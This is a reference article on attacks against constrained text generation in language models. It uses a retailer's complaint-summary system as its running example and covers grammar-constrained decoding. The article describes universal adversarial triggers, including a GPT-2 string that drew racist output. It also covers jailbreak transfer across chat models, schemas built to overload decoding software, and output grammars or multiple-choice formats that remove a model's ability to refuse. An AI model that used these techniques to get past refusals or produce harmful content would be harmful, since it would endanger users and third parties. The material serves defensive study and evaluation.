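# Adversarial robustness of constrained text generation in pretrained language models

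## What constrained generation is and how it can be attacked

Constrained text generation is the automatic production of text under rules that someone can check in the finished result. A rule may concern form, such as a valid data record or a maximum length, or content, such as a ban on insults. Most such systems now use pretrained language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and that developers then adapt to particular tasks. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes that these models increasingly serve as components in software pipelines and not only as chatbots. The next program in a pipeline can usually read only text in an agreed format. An attacker, meaning anyone who writes input to make the system fail, can try to make the model break a rule or to make it produce something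 harmful while still following the rule.

A retailer might use a language model to turn each customer complaint into a database record with two fields. One is a sentiment label, which must be "positive", "neutral" or "negative", and the other is a summary of at most 40 words. The summary must also contain no insults and must not guess at anyone's ethnicity. A few lines of code can check the label and count the words, but the two bans are harder to check. Whether a phrase is insulting depends partly on who reads it, and a remark about a surname or an accent can imply a guess about ethnicity.

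### One token at a time

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The surrounding program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens of a text, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

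The survey *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) builds its definitions on this factorisation. Training adjusts the network to make the texts in its training set as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of that product. This objective contains no rules about the output. Gârbacea and Mei also point out that the web text from which these models learn contains a good deal of toxicity, hate and bias, and that free generation gives no control over which parts of it the model reproduces.

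Suppose the model has reached the label field of a record and gives "negative" a probability of 0.70, "furious" 0.25 and "neutral" 0.05. "Furious" may well be the most accurate of the three words, but the database doesn't accept it, so one such record in four would fail.

Under this formula, the model commits to each token before it has produced the later ones, but a rule such as the 40-word limit applies to the whole text. Gârbacea and Mei give this as one reason why ordinary left-to-right models handle constraints badly, especially constraints on what must appear at an arbitrary place in the output. When the retailer supplies instructions and a customer's complaint, every factor becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c), where c contains the tokens of both. The formula has no separate term for trusted text.

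### Conditions, constraints and their kinds

Researchers have used "conditional", "controlled" and "constrained" generation more or less interchangeably. Gârbacea and Mei define a condition as a testable statement about the input and a constraint as a testable statement about the output. In machine translation, the source sentence is a condition, and the requirement that the translation use a client's technical vocabulary is a constraint. For the retailer, "the complaint is in English" is a condition and "the label is one of three" is a constraint.

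The distinction matters in practice, though the survey does not develop this point. An attacker who writes the input can make almost any condition false. But the operator receives the output before anyone else does, so the operator can at least inspect it and, when a program can test the constraint, reject any output that violates it.

The survey groups constraints into five kinds, which the complaint record covers except for one.

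| Kind | What the rule governs | Example | In the complaint record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Words, phrases or names that must or must not appear | A translation that contains prescribed technical terms | A list of banned swear words |
| Format | Length, number of sentences, order, rhyme | A poem in four-line stanzas | The two fields, the three labels, the 40 words |
| Semantic | Topic, sentiment, toxicity | A reply that stays on the subject and offends nobody | No insults |
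| Syntactic | Sentence structure | A paraphrase that follows a given parse tree | None |
| Utility | Properties of the text as a whole: style, readability, politeness, faithfulness to the source | A simplified text for readers with low literacy | No guess about ethnicity |

The placement of the last entry is debatable, partly because of the survey's own scheme. The survey treats faithfulness as a constraint, meaning a statement about the output, but checking whether a summary is faithful requires the original text. So does checking whether a summary obeys the ban on guessing. If a customer writes that she is Roma and that the shop assistant mocked her for it, including this in the summary would be accurate, and it may be the most important fact in the complaint. The same words would be an invention in the summary of a complaint about a late parcel. The swear-word list has a different problem,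 which is that it uses a lexical rule in place of a semantic one. The rule is easy to enforce but only loosely connected to what the retailer wants.

The survey also classifies constraints by how strictly a method enforces them. A hard constraint rules out every output that fails it, while a soft constraint scores how well an output fits and so makes violations less likely. As an example of a hard constraint, the survey describes a search procedure for image captions and similar texts that keeps several candidate sentences and tracks which of the required words each already contains. The finished sentence is guaranteed to contain them all, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of required words. The survey's example of a soft constraint comes from machine translation, where a user can set how polite the translation should be, but the system may override the setting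 when the source text carries strong politeness cues. Ordinary input was enough to override the constraint in this case, and an attacker could write input to do so deliberately.

The same rule can be soft in one system and hard in another. If the retailer writes "answer with one of these three labels" into its instructions, the rule is soft, because the model may not follow it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) notes that models that learn mainly from natural language do not inherently guarantee any predefined structure. If the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break the format, the rule is hard. Both approaches are in use. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) studies nine models that receive the schema (the machine-readable description of permitted fields and values) only as part of the prompt. It excludes commercial vendors' structured-output services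 because they differ in how strictly they enforce the schema. The field has changed considerably since 2022, when Gârbacea and Mei listed format rules among the neglected problems and judged hard constraints more difficult to satisfy than soft ones. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes token-level enforcement as the dominant approach to structured output.

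That progress concerns format, and there is no comparable device for "no insults", because software can block listed words but no list contains every insult. The survey adds that it is often possible to say whether an output meets a constraint, but hard to say how far it does, and harder still to judge this together with relevance and coherence. The retailer's record therefore includes some rules that software can guarantee and others that it can only make likely to be followed.

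### The case for resistance to attack

Gârbacea and Mei end with a list of open problems that includes attacks. Pretrained models learn from text that includes toxic and biased material, and constraints are meant to keep such material out of their output. Researchers have still found inputs that make the models produce it. They therefore argue that deploying these models safely and limiting their social harm and bias requires constrained generators that withstand attack.

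The survey relies on two lines of work to show that such inputs exist. The first searched for phrases that induce bias toward particular demographic groups. The second is *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). A trigger is a short string of tokens that an attacker adds to the start or end of an input. It is universal if the same string works on any input of the given type, so once one person finds it, many others can use it without examining the model.

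Stated generally, the search looked for the string a that minimises the average loss

E[ L(ỹ, f(a; t)) ]

where t is an input drawn from a dataset, f is the model, ỹ is the output that the attacker wants, and the loss L is small when the model produces ỹ. The search started from repeated filler words and used the model's gradients, which show how the loss would change with each token, to pick better replacements step by step. This takes full access to the internals of some model, though not necessarily of the model that the attacker finally targets.

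Most of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked were small, single-task networks, including one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Adding three words to the start of the text cut this classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three words cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with one added word and to 13% with ten.

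In other models, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word lowered accuracy on pairs where it does follow (entailed pairs) from 89.94% to 0.55%. Accuracy fell just as far in a model that the researchers had not used in the search. On contradictory pairs, accuracy fell much less, by 8 to 19 points on average. The training data largely explained these results. The people who wrote the contradictory examples had favoured certain words, the models had learned to treat those words as signs of contradiction, and the search had rediscovered them. Adding the words most strongly associated with the "contradiction" label, without any search, lowered one model's accuracy on entailed pairs to below 4%.

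In question answering, the models had to copy their answer from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues inserted an answer they had chosen into the paragraph, surrounded it with trigger tokens, and counted a success only when the model returned exactly that answer. On the model used in the search for triggers, this worked for 31.6% of "why" questions and for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The paper's abstract reports 72% for "why" questions, but that result comes from using a trimmed version of the trigger on a model that was not used in the search.

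The result closest to present systems is an attack on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Researchers searched for a prompt that would make racist statements probable, using about thirty hand-written examples as targets, and found a nonsensical string of six tokens. They judged 98% of the 100 texts GPT-2 generated from this string to be racial or offensive, and 63% to be explicitly racist. Because the string happened to include the name of a demographic group, they also tried that name alone as the prompt, and only 2% of 100 texts were explicitly racist. The same string was nearly as effective on the 345-million-parameter version, whose outputs were more fluent and explicitly racist 58% of the time.

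The GPT-2 evidence is narrow because it comes from one string, two sizes of one model, and a hundred samples read by the people who ran the attack. It also does not support the claim in Gârbacea and Mei's survey that triggers work even on models that developers have carefully optimised against them. Wallace and colleagues tested no such model and named defence as future work. Their finding more relevant to constrained generation is that a model under attack can still follow a rule about the form of its output. The review classifier still gave one of its two permitted labels. The question-answering models still copied from the paragraph, and this rule helped the attacker, who had written part of the paragraph.

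Later work extended and limited the result. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the GPT-2 string, unchanged, also drew racist and offensive text from OPT-350M, a different company's model. That same year, other researchers adapted the search to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their results led many to believe that a trigger found on one such model would work on most others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They measured how much attaching a trigger to 25 unsafe instructions increased the share of harmful answers.

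Triggers transferred unevenly between models, and much depended on how a model had learned to refuse. Models trained on comparative judgements of answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, were very hard to attack. On three of them, triggers optimised on other models produced no average increase in harmful answers, and even triggers optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. Models that had only learned to imitate examples of good answers were much easier to attack, though they had looked safe beforehand. One of these, fine-tuned with a few hundred safety demonstrations, gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of unsafe requests without a trigger, averaged over five benchmarks, so good behaviour on plain harmful requests is weak evidence of how a model will behave under attack.

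Meade and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one search method and ran each search for at most a day, and they do not claim that no transferable trigger exists for the more robust models. They also reproduced the earlier success against GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Operators cannot count on triggers looking like gibberish, either. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) observes that simple heuristics can catch the ungrammatical triggers of 2019, and sets out to generate natural-sounding ones instead.

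### A working definition of robustness

None of this yields a standard that the retailer could hold its own system to. The definition that follows is this reference's own. Let a be the part of the input that an attacker writes, and A the set of everything the attacker is able to supply. Let b be the rest of the input and y the output. Write C for the constraint and S for a safety rule, which may look at the input as well as the output. The system is robust at level ε if, for every a in A,

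Pr[ y satisfies both C and S ] ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability comes from the random choice of tokens. In words: whatever the attacker sends, the output keeps the format and does no harm, except with a small probability ε.

The definition is demanding because it applies to every member of A. A complaint system that handles a million ordinary messages correctly but always fails on one peculiar message does not meet it for any ε below 1, because the attacker will send that message. Testing tries only some members of A, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the failure) can show that a system is not robust, but a low rate cannot show that it is. Where software enforces C by construction, C is certain to hold, and all of ε is available for failures of S.

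ε also applies to each attempt, and an attacker may make many. With ε at 0.001, somebody who can submit a thousand complaints, and whose attempts each fail or succeed independently at that limit, has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Limits on how often one person may submit are therefore part of the system's robustness in practice.

A program can satisfy the definition without being useful. For example, it could ignore the complaint and always return "neutral" with the summary "A customer wrote to us", which follows the required format and insults nobody. This program would fail if S required accuracy, but safety rules usually don't. Anyone who applies the definition therefore needs to measure usefulness separately, including how often the system declines or blocks harmless complaints.

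How large A is depends on who may write what. Four parties supply text to a system like the retailer's:

- The user, here the customer, writes the complaint. If the form is on a public website, this can be anyone.
- Authors of retrieved documents write text that the system fetches to help with its task, such as a courier's delivery note or a review on the product page. They may have no dealings with the retailer, and the customer may never see what they wrote.
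- The operator, here the retailer, writes the system prompt, the instructions that come before any complaint.
- The author of the schema chooses the field names, the permitted values and any descriptions attached to them. Often this is the operator. A firm that processes complaints for many shops, however, may accept a schema from each shop, and then a stranger writes it.

People easily overlook the schema because it looks like configuration rather than text. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel* treats field names as a place to put instructions, and compares scores on school mathematics problems with the instruction in different positions. A schema written by an attacker is in one respect worse than a hostile complaint, because the attacker decides which outputs are possible and can also influence which of them the model produces.

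### Three ways for the complaint record to fail

A customer, or somebody posing as one, ends a complaint by asking for a long and heartfelt personal reply. The model returns three paragraphs of apology with no record, or a record with the label "furious" and a 70-word summary. In both cases the constraint C is broken. This can happen without an attacker, since small open models often produce malformed records on ordinary tasks. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) lists missing fields and prices written as strings instead of numbers among the typical faults. A broken record is a nuisance, and it can do damage if the next program accepts it, but a validator catches it, and token-level enforcement can prevent most such failures.

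Suppose the complaint now says that the courier was rude and calls him several names. The model returns a valid record ("negative", 31 words, every field in place), but the summary repeats one of the names or adds that the courier was probably an immigrant. The output satisfies C but violates S because the text is harmful. A format validator passes the record, and the company's staff see the insult presented as a neutral database entry. Enforcing the schema more strictly would not help, because it guarantees only the record's form. For this reason, *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* scores the validity of a record and the accuracy of its content separately. If a phrase in the complaint instead changes the label from "negative" to "positive", as the 2019 triggers did to film reviews, the record contains no offensive word, but a person with a serious grievance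 gets no answer. Whether that breaches S depends on how the retailer has written its safety rule, which is a good reason to write the rule down before testing.

The example of the insulted courier also shows that the retailer's rules can conflict. A faithful summary of an abusive complaint would mention the abuse. A capable model will often find a sentence that satisfies both rules, such as "The customer used abusive language about the courier", but only because the summary field allows free text.

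In the last kind of failure, the constraint excludes every safe answer. No output y satisfies both C and S, so no amount of training can make the model produce one. Suppose that someone adds a required field for the customer's ethnicity to the schema, with a fixed list of groups as its permitted values and no entry for "not stated". If a complaint about a late parcel contains no hint of the customer's ethnicity, every record that fits the schema must contain a guess. The original schema has a milder form of the same defect. An empty message, or one in a language that the model cannot read, must still receive one of three sentiment labels, and "neutral" then records an opinion that nobody expressed.

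In the logs, this looks like one of the other two failures, so it is easy to fix the wrong thing. If the prompt only requests the format, the model may refuse in plain prose, which the operator sees as a broken record. If the operator then enforces the format, the model produces a valid record with an invented ethnicity instead of refusing. The problem is the list of permitted values, and the fix is to add one that lets the model decline or report that the evidence is missing.

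## Enforcing a format token by token

Grammar-constrained decoding is the usual way to strictly limit a model to the retailer's three labels. A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings are valid. Software can translate a schema for JSON, a common text format for data records, into a grammar and enforce it while the model generates text.

### One step of the algorithm

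An incremental parser runs alongside the model. It reads text piece by piece and keeps track of where the text stands in the grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the arrangement, in which every token goes through the same cycle:

1. The parser reads the output so far.
2. It returns every token that could come next, meaning every token after which at least one valid output is still reachable.
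3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples a token from them and appends it. The parser permits the token that ends the text only when the text is complete.

Write s for the output so far, c for the instructions and the complaint, and v for a candidate token. Let m(s, v) be 1 if s followed by v can still grow into a valid output, and 0 otherwise. The software samples from

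q(v | s, c) = p(v | s, c) · m(s, v) / Σᵤ p(u | s, c) · m(s, u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. In the earlier example the model gave "negative" 0.70, "furious" 0.25 and "neutral" 0.05. The mask removes "furious", which leaves 0.75, and division by 0.75 gives "negative" 0.93 and "neutral" 0.07.

Tokens rarely match the units of a grammar exactly. A model might produce "negative" as "ne" followed by "gative", and after "ne" the label could still become "neutral". *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the software handles this. The parser advances only when a whole word of the grammar is complete. Until then, a second component, the lexer, tracks the characters and keeps a list of the words that still fit.

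Token-by-token enforcement works with any rule for picking tokens, but it needs the model's probabilities at every step. In 2023 this meant it could not be used on models offered only through a commercial interface. Several providers now enforce formats themselves.

### What the mask guarantees

The complaint is part of c, which appears in p but not in m. However much the complaint changes the model's probabilities, "furious" still ends up with a probability of exactly zero. If the parser is correct, every finished record has the right fields and one of the three labels, even when the complaint is hostile.

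Enforcing a format gives no comparable guarantee about the content, as the example of the insulted courier showed. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested this on function calls, where a model must answer a request by naming a function and its arguments in JSON. For the open model Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of calls that a program could read from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced readable calls every time, and enforcement left their shares of correct calls unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. The mask blocks refusals in plain prose, which the next section discusses.

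The guarantee also covers only outputs that finish. Operators cap the number of tokens per answer, and a record that reaches the cap is cut off before its closing bracket, which makes it invalid even though every prefix was legal. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that only 92.2% of enforced outputs were valid, and only 81.4% for LaTeX, a markup language for documents. They don't explain the shortfall, but truncation is a likely cause of at least some of it, because they allowed 8,192 tokens per answer and their published XML grammar doesn't limit the length of the text fields.

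An attacker can cause this deliberately with a complaint that draws the model into an endless summary, which would break the format constraint without producing a forbidden token. The operator can prevent this by writing length limits into the grammar for each text field and for white space, which many grammars allow in any quantity. The longest valid record is then finite, and the operator can set the cap above its length.

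### Masking and the model's own valid outputs

Masking gives different results from generating many unconstrained answers and keeping the valid ones, because m records only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to produce one.

Suppose that the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, the model completes a valid output with probability 0.01; after B, with probability 0.9. Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask leaves both alone and the software picks A 90% of the time. Now generate freely and discard the failures:

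- A followed by a valid ending: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- B followed by a valid ending: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Valid outputs have a total probability of 0.099, and B accounts for 91% of that (0.09 / 0.099), so masking has reversed the model's ranking.

This can happen in a label field that allows only "positive", "negative" and "neutral". Suppose a complaint is full of both praise and anger, and the model gives "ne" a probability of 0.9, almost all of it for "neither", and "pos" 0.1, for "positive". The mask allows "ne" because "negative" and "neutral" begin that way, then blocks "neither" at the next step. Nine times in ten, the record is therefore labelled "negative" or "neutral", although the model gave both labels very little probability. An attacker could try to exploit this by making the model favour a forbidden word that starts like the label the attacker wants.

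Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, that rate fell to 30%. The model starts with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allows only 00000.

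The exact rule is short. Let h(s) be the probability that the model, writing freely from s, ends with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls this the survival probability, and derives from Bayes' rule that

p(v | s, valid output) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

where sv is s with v added, and c is left out for brevity. Masking amounts to replacing h(sv) by 1 wherever it is above zero. Nobody can compute h exactly for a realistic model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and each of those depends on the entire text before it.

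### Correcting the distortion

Generating freely until a valid output appears gives the exact distribution. This takes about ten attempts per record in the example (1 / 0.099), but with a strict grammar and a long output it can take far too many to be practical.

Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm that learns h from its own samples. It starts by estimating h as 1 for every permitted token, as masking does. After each sample, it uses the probability that the mask removed at each step to lower the estimates for the prefixes in that sample. In the example, suppose the token after A or B decides whether the output is valid. After one sample through A, the algorithm has measured that 99% of what follows A is invalid, and A's share falls from 90% to 8%. A second sample, through B, brings it to the correct 9%.

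Real grammars have far more branches. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the algorithm can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) adds that it slows down most when many different kinds of error are possible, since it has to discover each one. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) attributes a remaining distortion to the use of masked generation for each sample. Its own method generates freely, records the failed prefixes and avoids them afterwards, which keeps the distribution exact at every stage. In a small efficiency test by Özgü and colleagues, this method still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

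Sequential Monte Carlo runs several partial outputs, called particles, side by side. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) introduced it for steering language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They reported that it needs about as much computation as beam search, which also tracks several candidates at once. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, the algorithm first extends each particle by one token that the mask permits. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability of all the tokens the mask permitted at that step. Finally, it resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.

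With ten particles in the A and B example, about nine start with A and one with B. At the next token, each A particle's weight shrinks to 0.01 and the B particle's to 0.9. The totals are 0.09 and 0.9, so B gets the correct 91% of the weight. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that no particle starts with B, and reweighting cannot recover B in that case.

Loula and colleagues used ten particles on four tasks. On writing database queries, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.1% without a grammar, 55.9% with masking, and 59.7% with masking and corrected weights. On stating a planning goal in a formal language, the correction made no significant difference. On every task except database queries, large gains came from checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as running a half-written program on a test case to see whether it fails. For database queries, the slow check tested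 whether a column belongs to the table being queried. Adding it to plain masking raised accuracy to 58.1%, a smaller gain than correcting the weights gave. The slow checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but using ten particles also requires generating ten texts.

Özgü and colleagues try to make the correction with very little extra computation. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, record whether each one was valid, and train a very small model to predict validity from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the candidate token. During generation, they use this prediction in place of h. Averaged over their grammars, their method was four to five times closer to the exact distribution than masking, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), and no more than 1.25 times slower. Park's algorithm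 was up to 20 times slower than masking and about ten times further from the exact distribution than the new method, which implies that under these conditions it did worse on average than the masking it was supposed to correct.

The small model only reweights tokens that the mask already permits, so it can't break the format guarantee. But it learns from ordinary outputs, so its estimates could be badly off if an attacker's input produces unusual ones. The same limit applies to *GrammarRL* (2026), which trains the language model itself while the mask is on and rewards it for complete outputs.

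These corrections matter less for a system under attack than for the quality of ordinary answers. They restore the model's own relative probabilities for the valid outputs, and under attack those probabilities are part of the problem.

### What a format costs in accuracy

Studies disagree about how much a required format reduces accuracy and which part of the process causes the loss. An operator who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and may also turn on the mask.

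Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models. Under the mask, models trained to follow instructions often got worse at generating text but held steady at classification, while base models, which have had no such training, often improved. Schall and de Melo attribute the losses to the mask, which in their analysis pushes models away from the wording they would otherwise use and into structured text that they produce with less confidence.

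Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask by running the same prompts with and without the mask. They tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on four formats and three sets of problems in mathematics, science and logic. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

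Verma also separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, but reached the opposite conclusion. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, the request made little difference or even helped, while the mask lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.3 points. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, mostly studied requests without enforcement and found losses ranging from zero to 36 points. The table gives accuracy in percent for JSON.

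| Study and model | Problems | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | Grade school | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | Grade school | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | Grade school | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Competition | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Competition | 91.8 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
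| Fan, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Competition, hardest level | 88.7 | 52.5 | – |
| Fan, GPT-4o-mini | Competition, hardest level | 62.3 | 34.3 | – |
| Fan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Competition, hardest level | 89.3 | 88.7 | – |

Two models each appear in two studies with very different results, so the choice of model can't fully explain the differences. Problem difficulty explains much of the rest. When Fan gave four models grade-school problems from the collection that Verma used, requesting JSON changed their accuracy by at most 4 points, and none of the changes was significant. Verma tested no harder problems, so the small effect found in that study doesn't refute Lee and colleagues' findings.

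Their own average also obscures differences between formats and subjects, because it combines four formats and three subjects. In their results for JSON and competition mathematics alone, the six open models lose an average of 6.6 points from the request and a further 4.3 from the mask. The request still causes the larger loss, but the mask's share is no longer small.

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's study and none in the study by Lee and colleagues. Fan attributes most of that loss to truncation. The schema required a restatement of the problem, the known values, the approach and verified steps before the final answer, and the model ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues required only a reasoning field and an answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a token limit four times as large and no answers cut off, so truncation does not explain its loss.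 The long instructions don't explain it either, because GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% with the same requirements in ordinary prose and 34.3% with JSON.

Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 80.5% to 55.2% over five runs is far too large to be chance, though it comes from one engine and one small set of problems. Lee and colleagues didn't test this model, but they report a more extreme case in an appendix, where GPT-5.4-nano lost about 3 points on competition mathematics when they requested XML and 59 when they enforced it. Its outputs shrank to less than half their length, and it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. It did fine with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had covered only JSON. The mask therefore does little harm to most models but severe harm in a few combinations of model and format, which an average over many models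 will not reveal.

Lee and colleagues counted an answer as correct even when its format was broken, which is the right way to measure reasoning but leaves out the benefit of enforcing a format. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered the share of correct answers from 57.3% to 55.7%. If validity and correctness were unrelated, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct would rise from about 32% to 51%. For a pipeline that discards unreadable records, that gain far outweighs the 1.6-point drop in correct answers.

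Enforcing a format can raise accuracy when a correct answer has to follow that format, as a database query does. Loula and colleagues found that a grammar helped in every task where they used one. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a grammar that fits the target language helps small models more than large ones.

Researchers disagree less about the remedies than about the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues let the model answer freely, then asked it in a second call to put the answer into the required format. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved 43 and worsened 11. Fan's similar two-phase prompt recovered 80% to 87% of the loss in the two models with the largest losses. Accuracy fell most, from 60% to 10%, when Fan forced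 GPT-4o-mini to answer only through a function call, with no room to reason.

Schall and de Melo's evidence suggests that a mask is fairly safe for the retailer's sentiment label, which is a classification task. The mask is riskier for the summary. As Verma recommends, the retailer should test its own model on its own schema with and without the mask before relying on the mask. A further run with no format would show how much requesting the format reduces performance.

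### Schemas that overload the software

An ordinary schema adds only modest computation. Verma found that generation under a JSON schema in vLLM, a program for serving open models, was 1.05 to 1.27 times slower than free generation. But the enforcing software will process any schema it receives, including one written by a stranger, as at the firm that handles complaints for many shops.

Before generating the first token, the software typically reads the schema, expands its internal references, builds a machine that follows the resulting grammar, and works out which of the model's tens of thousands of tokens each state of the machine permits. Even a short schema can require an enormous amount of this work. Definitions can refer to other definitions, and if each level doubles the expanded size, 30 levels produce about a billion copies. Similarly, some text patterns of length n need a machine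 with about 2ⁿ states. Rules that refer to themselves are a normal way to describe nested data, but a careless parser can follow one forever without reading any text. If someone keeps sending slightly different schemas, even simple ones, software that keeps every compiled schema for reuse will eventually fill its memory or disk.

A malformed schema causes harm faster. An invalid pattern or an unexpected type raises an error, which stops the server process if the code doesn't catch it. One process often handles many users' requests at once, so a single bad schema can make all those requests fail.

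The defences are ordinary engineering limits, which the operator has to apply at the right stage:

- Size: cap the schema's length before reading it, and cap the number of rules and states after expansion, because the short schemas are the deceptive ones. Cap the number of permitted values and repetitions as well.
- Depth: limit how far definitions and data may nest, and reject rules that can refer to themselves without consuming text.
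- Time and memory: compile each schema in a separate process with a deadline and a memory ceiling, so that a crash costs one request. Give the store of compiled schemas a maximum size too.
- Output: limit tokens and elapsed time per answer, since a valid grammar can still permit endless text.

The retailer can avoid most of this by compiling its one schema when the system starts and accepting no others. The firm with many clients could let each shop choose field types from a menu, then build the schema itself.

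If enforcement fails, the system should return an error rather than fall back on unmasked generation. The fallback would keep the service running, but it would also let anyone who can crash or stall the parser switch the constraint off.

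## Formats that leave no room to refuse

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in prose, with an apology, a reason or both. Every record in the retailer's format begins with a brace, so if software enforces the format, the mask gives the first token of a prose refusal a probability of zero, however likely that token would otherwise be.

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, state this formally. Let R be the set of refusals that the model has learned, and L(G) the set of outputs that the grammar G permits. Then, for every prompt c,

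if R ∩ L(G) = ∅, then Pr[ y ∈ R | c, G ] = 0

A grammar that rules out refusals shifts their probability to the outputs it allows. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a prose refusal 99% of the time, harmful content in the required format 0.9% of the time, and harmless content in that format 0.1% of the time. Ignoring the further distortion from token-by-token masking, the allowed answers keep their 9-to-1 ratio under the grammar, so the share of harmful answers rises from 0.9% to 90%. More refusal training may not help. If it raises the refusal rate to 99.9% and shrinks the other two rates in proportion, 90% of answers under the grammar are still harmful.

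Some formats only partly prevent refusals. The retailer's summary field accepts any text, so a model could decline there, but it would still have to pick a sentiment label, and the next program would file the result as an ordinary record. A format that the operator only requests in the prompt does not prevent refusals, but models still refuse less often under such a format, so the mask is only part of the problem.

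### Questions with only harmful answers

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 models without enforcing any output format. Their annotators wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, 60 in each of five categories: public disorder, deceiving institutions, violence, property crime and fraud, and invasion of privacy. Each question came with four possible answers, all harmful and plausible. The team translated everything into English and put each question to the models in seven prompt formats. The mildest was the open question alone. Later formats added the four answers, then told the model to choose one, then told it to choose and explain. The last two also asked for a concrete procedure.

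GPT-4o scored the responses on two scales. The broader one counted any response that gave harmful help or selected or justified a harmful option, but not a bare letter. The stricter one required usable steps, or information that made the harm substantially easier to carry out. On the stricter scale, the average rate in Chinese rose from 4.7% with the open question to 53.4% with "choose and explain". In English, it rose from 5.0% to 51.7%.

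Many models refused again when asked for a concrete procedure. In the last format, the average fell back to 31.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in English, perhaps because the request resembled the open harmful questions that safety training covers. Chen and colleagues can't confirm such an explanation because their formats change several things at once.

In a narrower comparison on GPT-4o in Chinese, dropping the request for an explanation hardly changed the broader rate (31.0% to 30.0%), but dropping the four answers cut it to 8.7%. In another test on four models, the researchers kept the harmful question and replaced the four answers with harmless ones. The stricter rate fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to 2.0% or less, although the models usually still chose an answer. So the tendency to complete multiple-choice questions is not enough to cause the harm.

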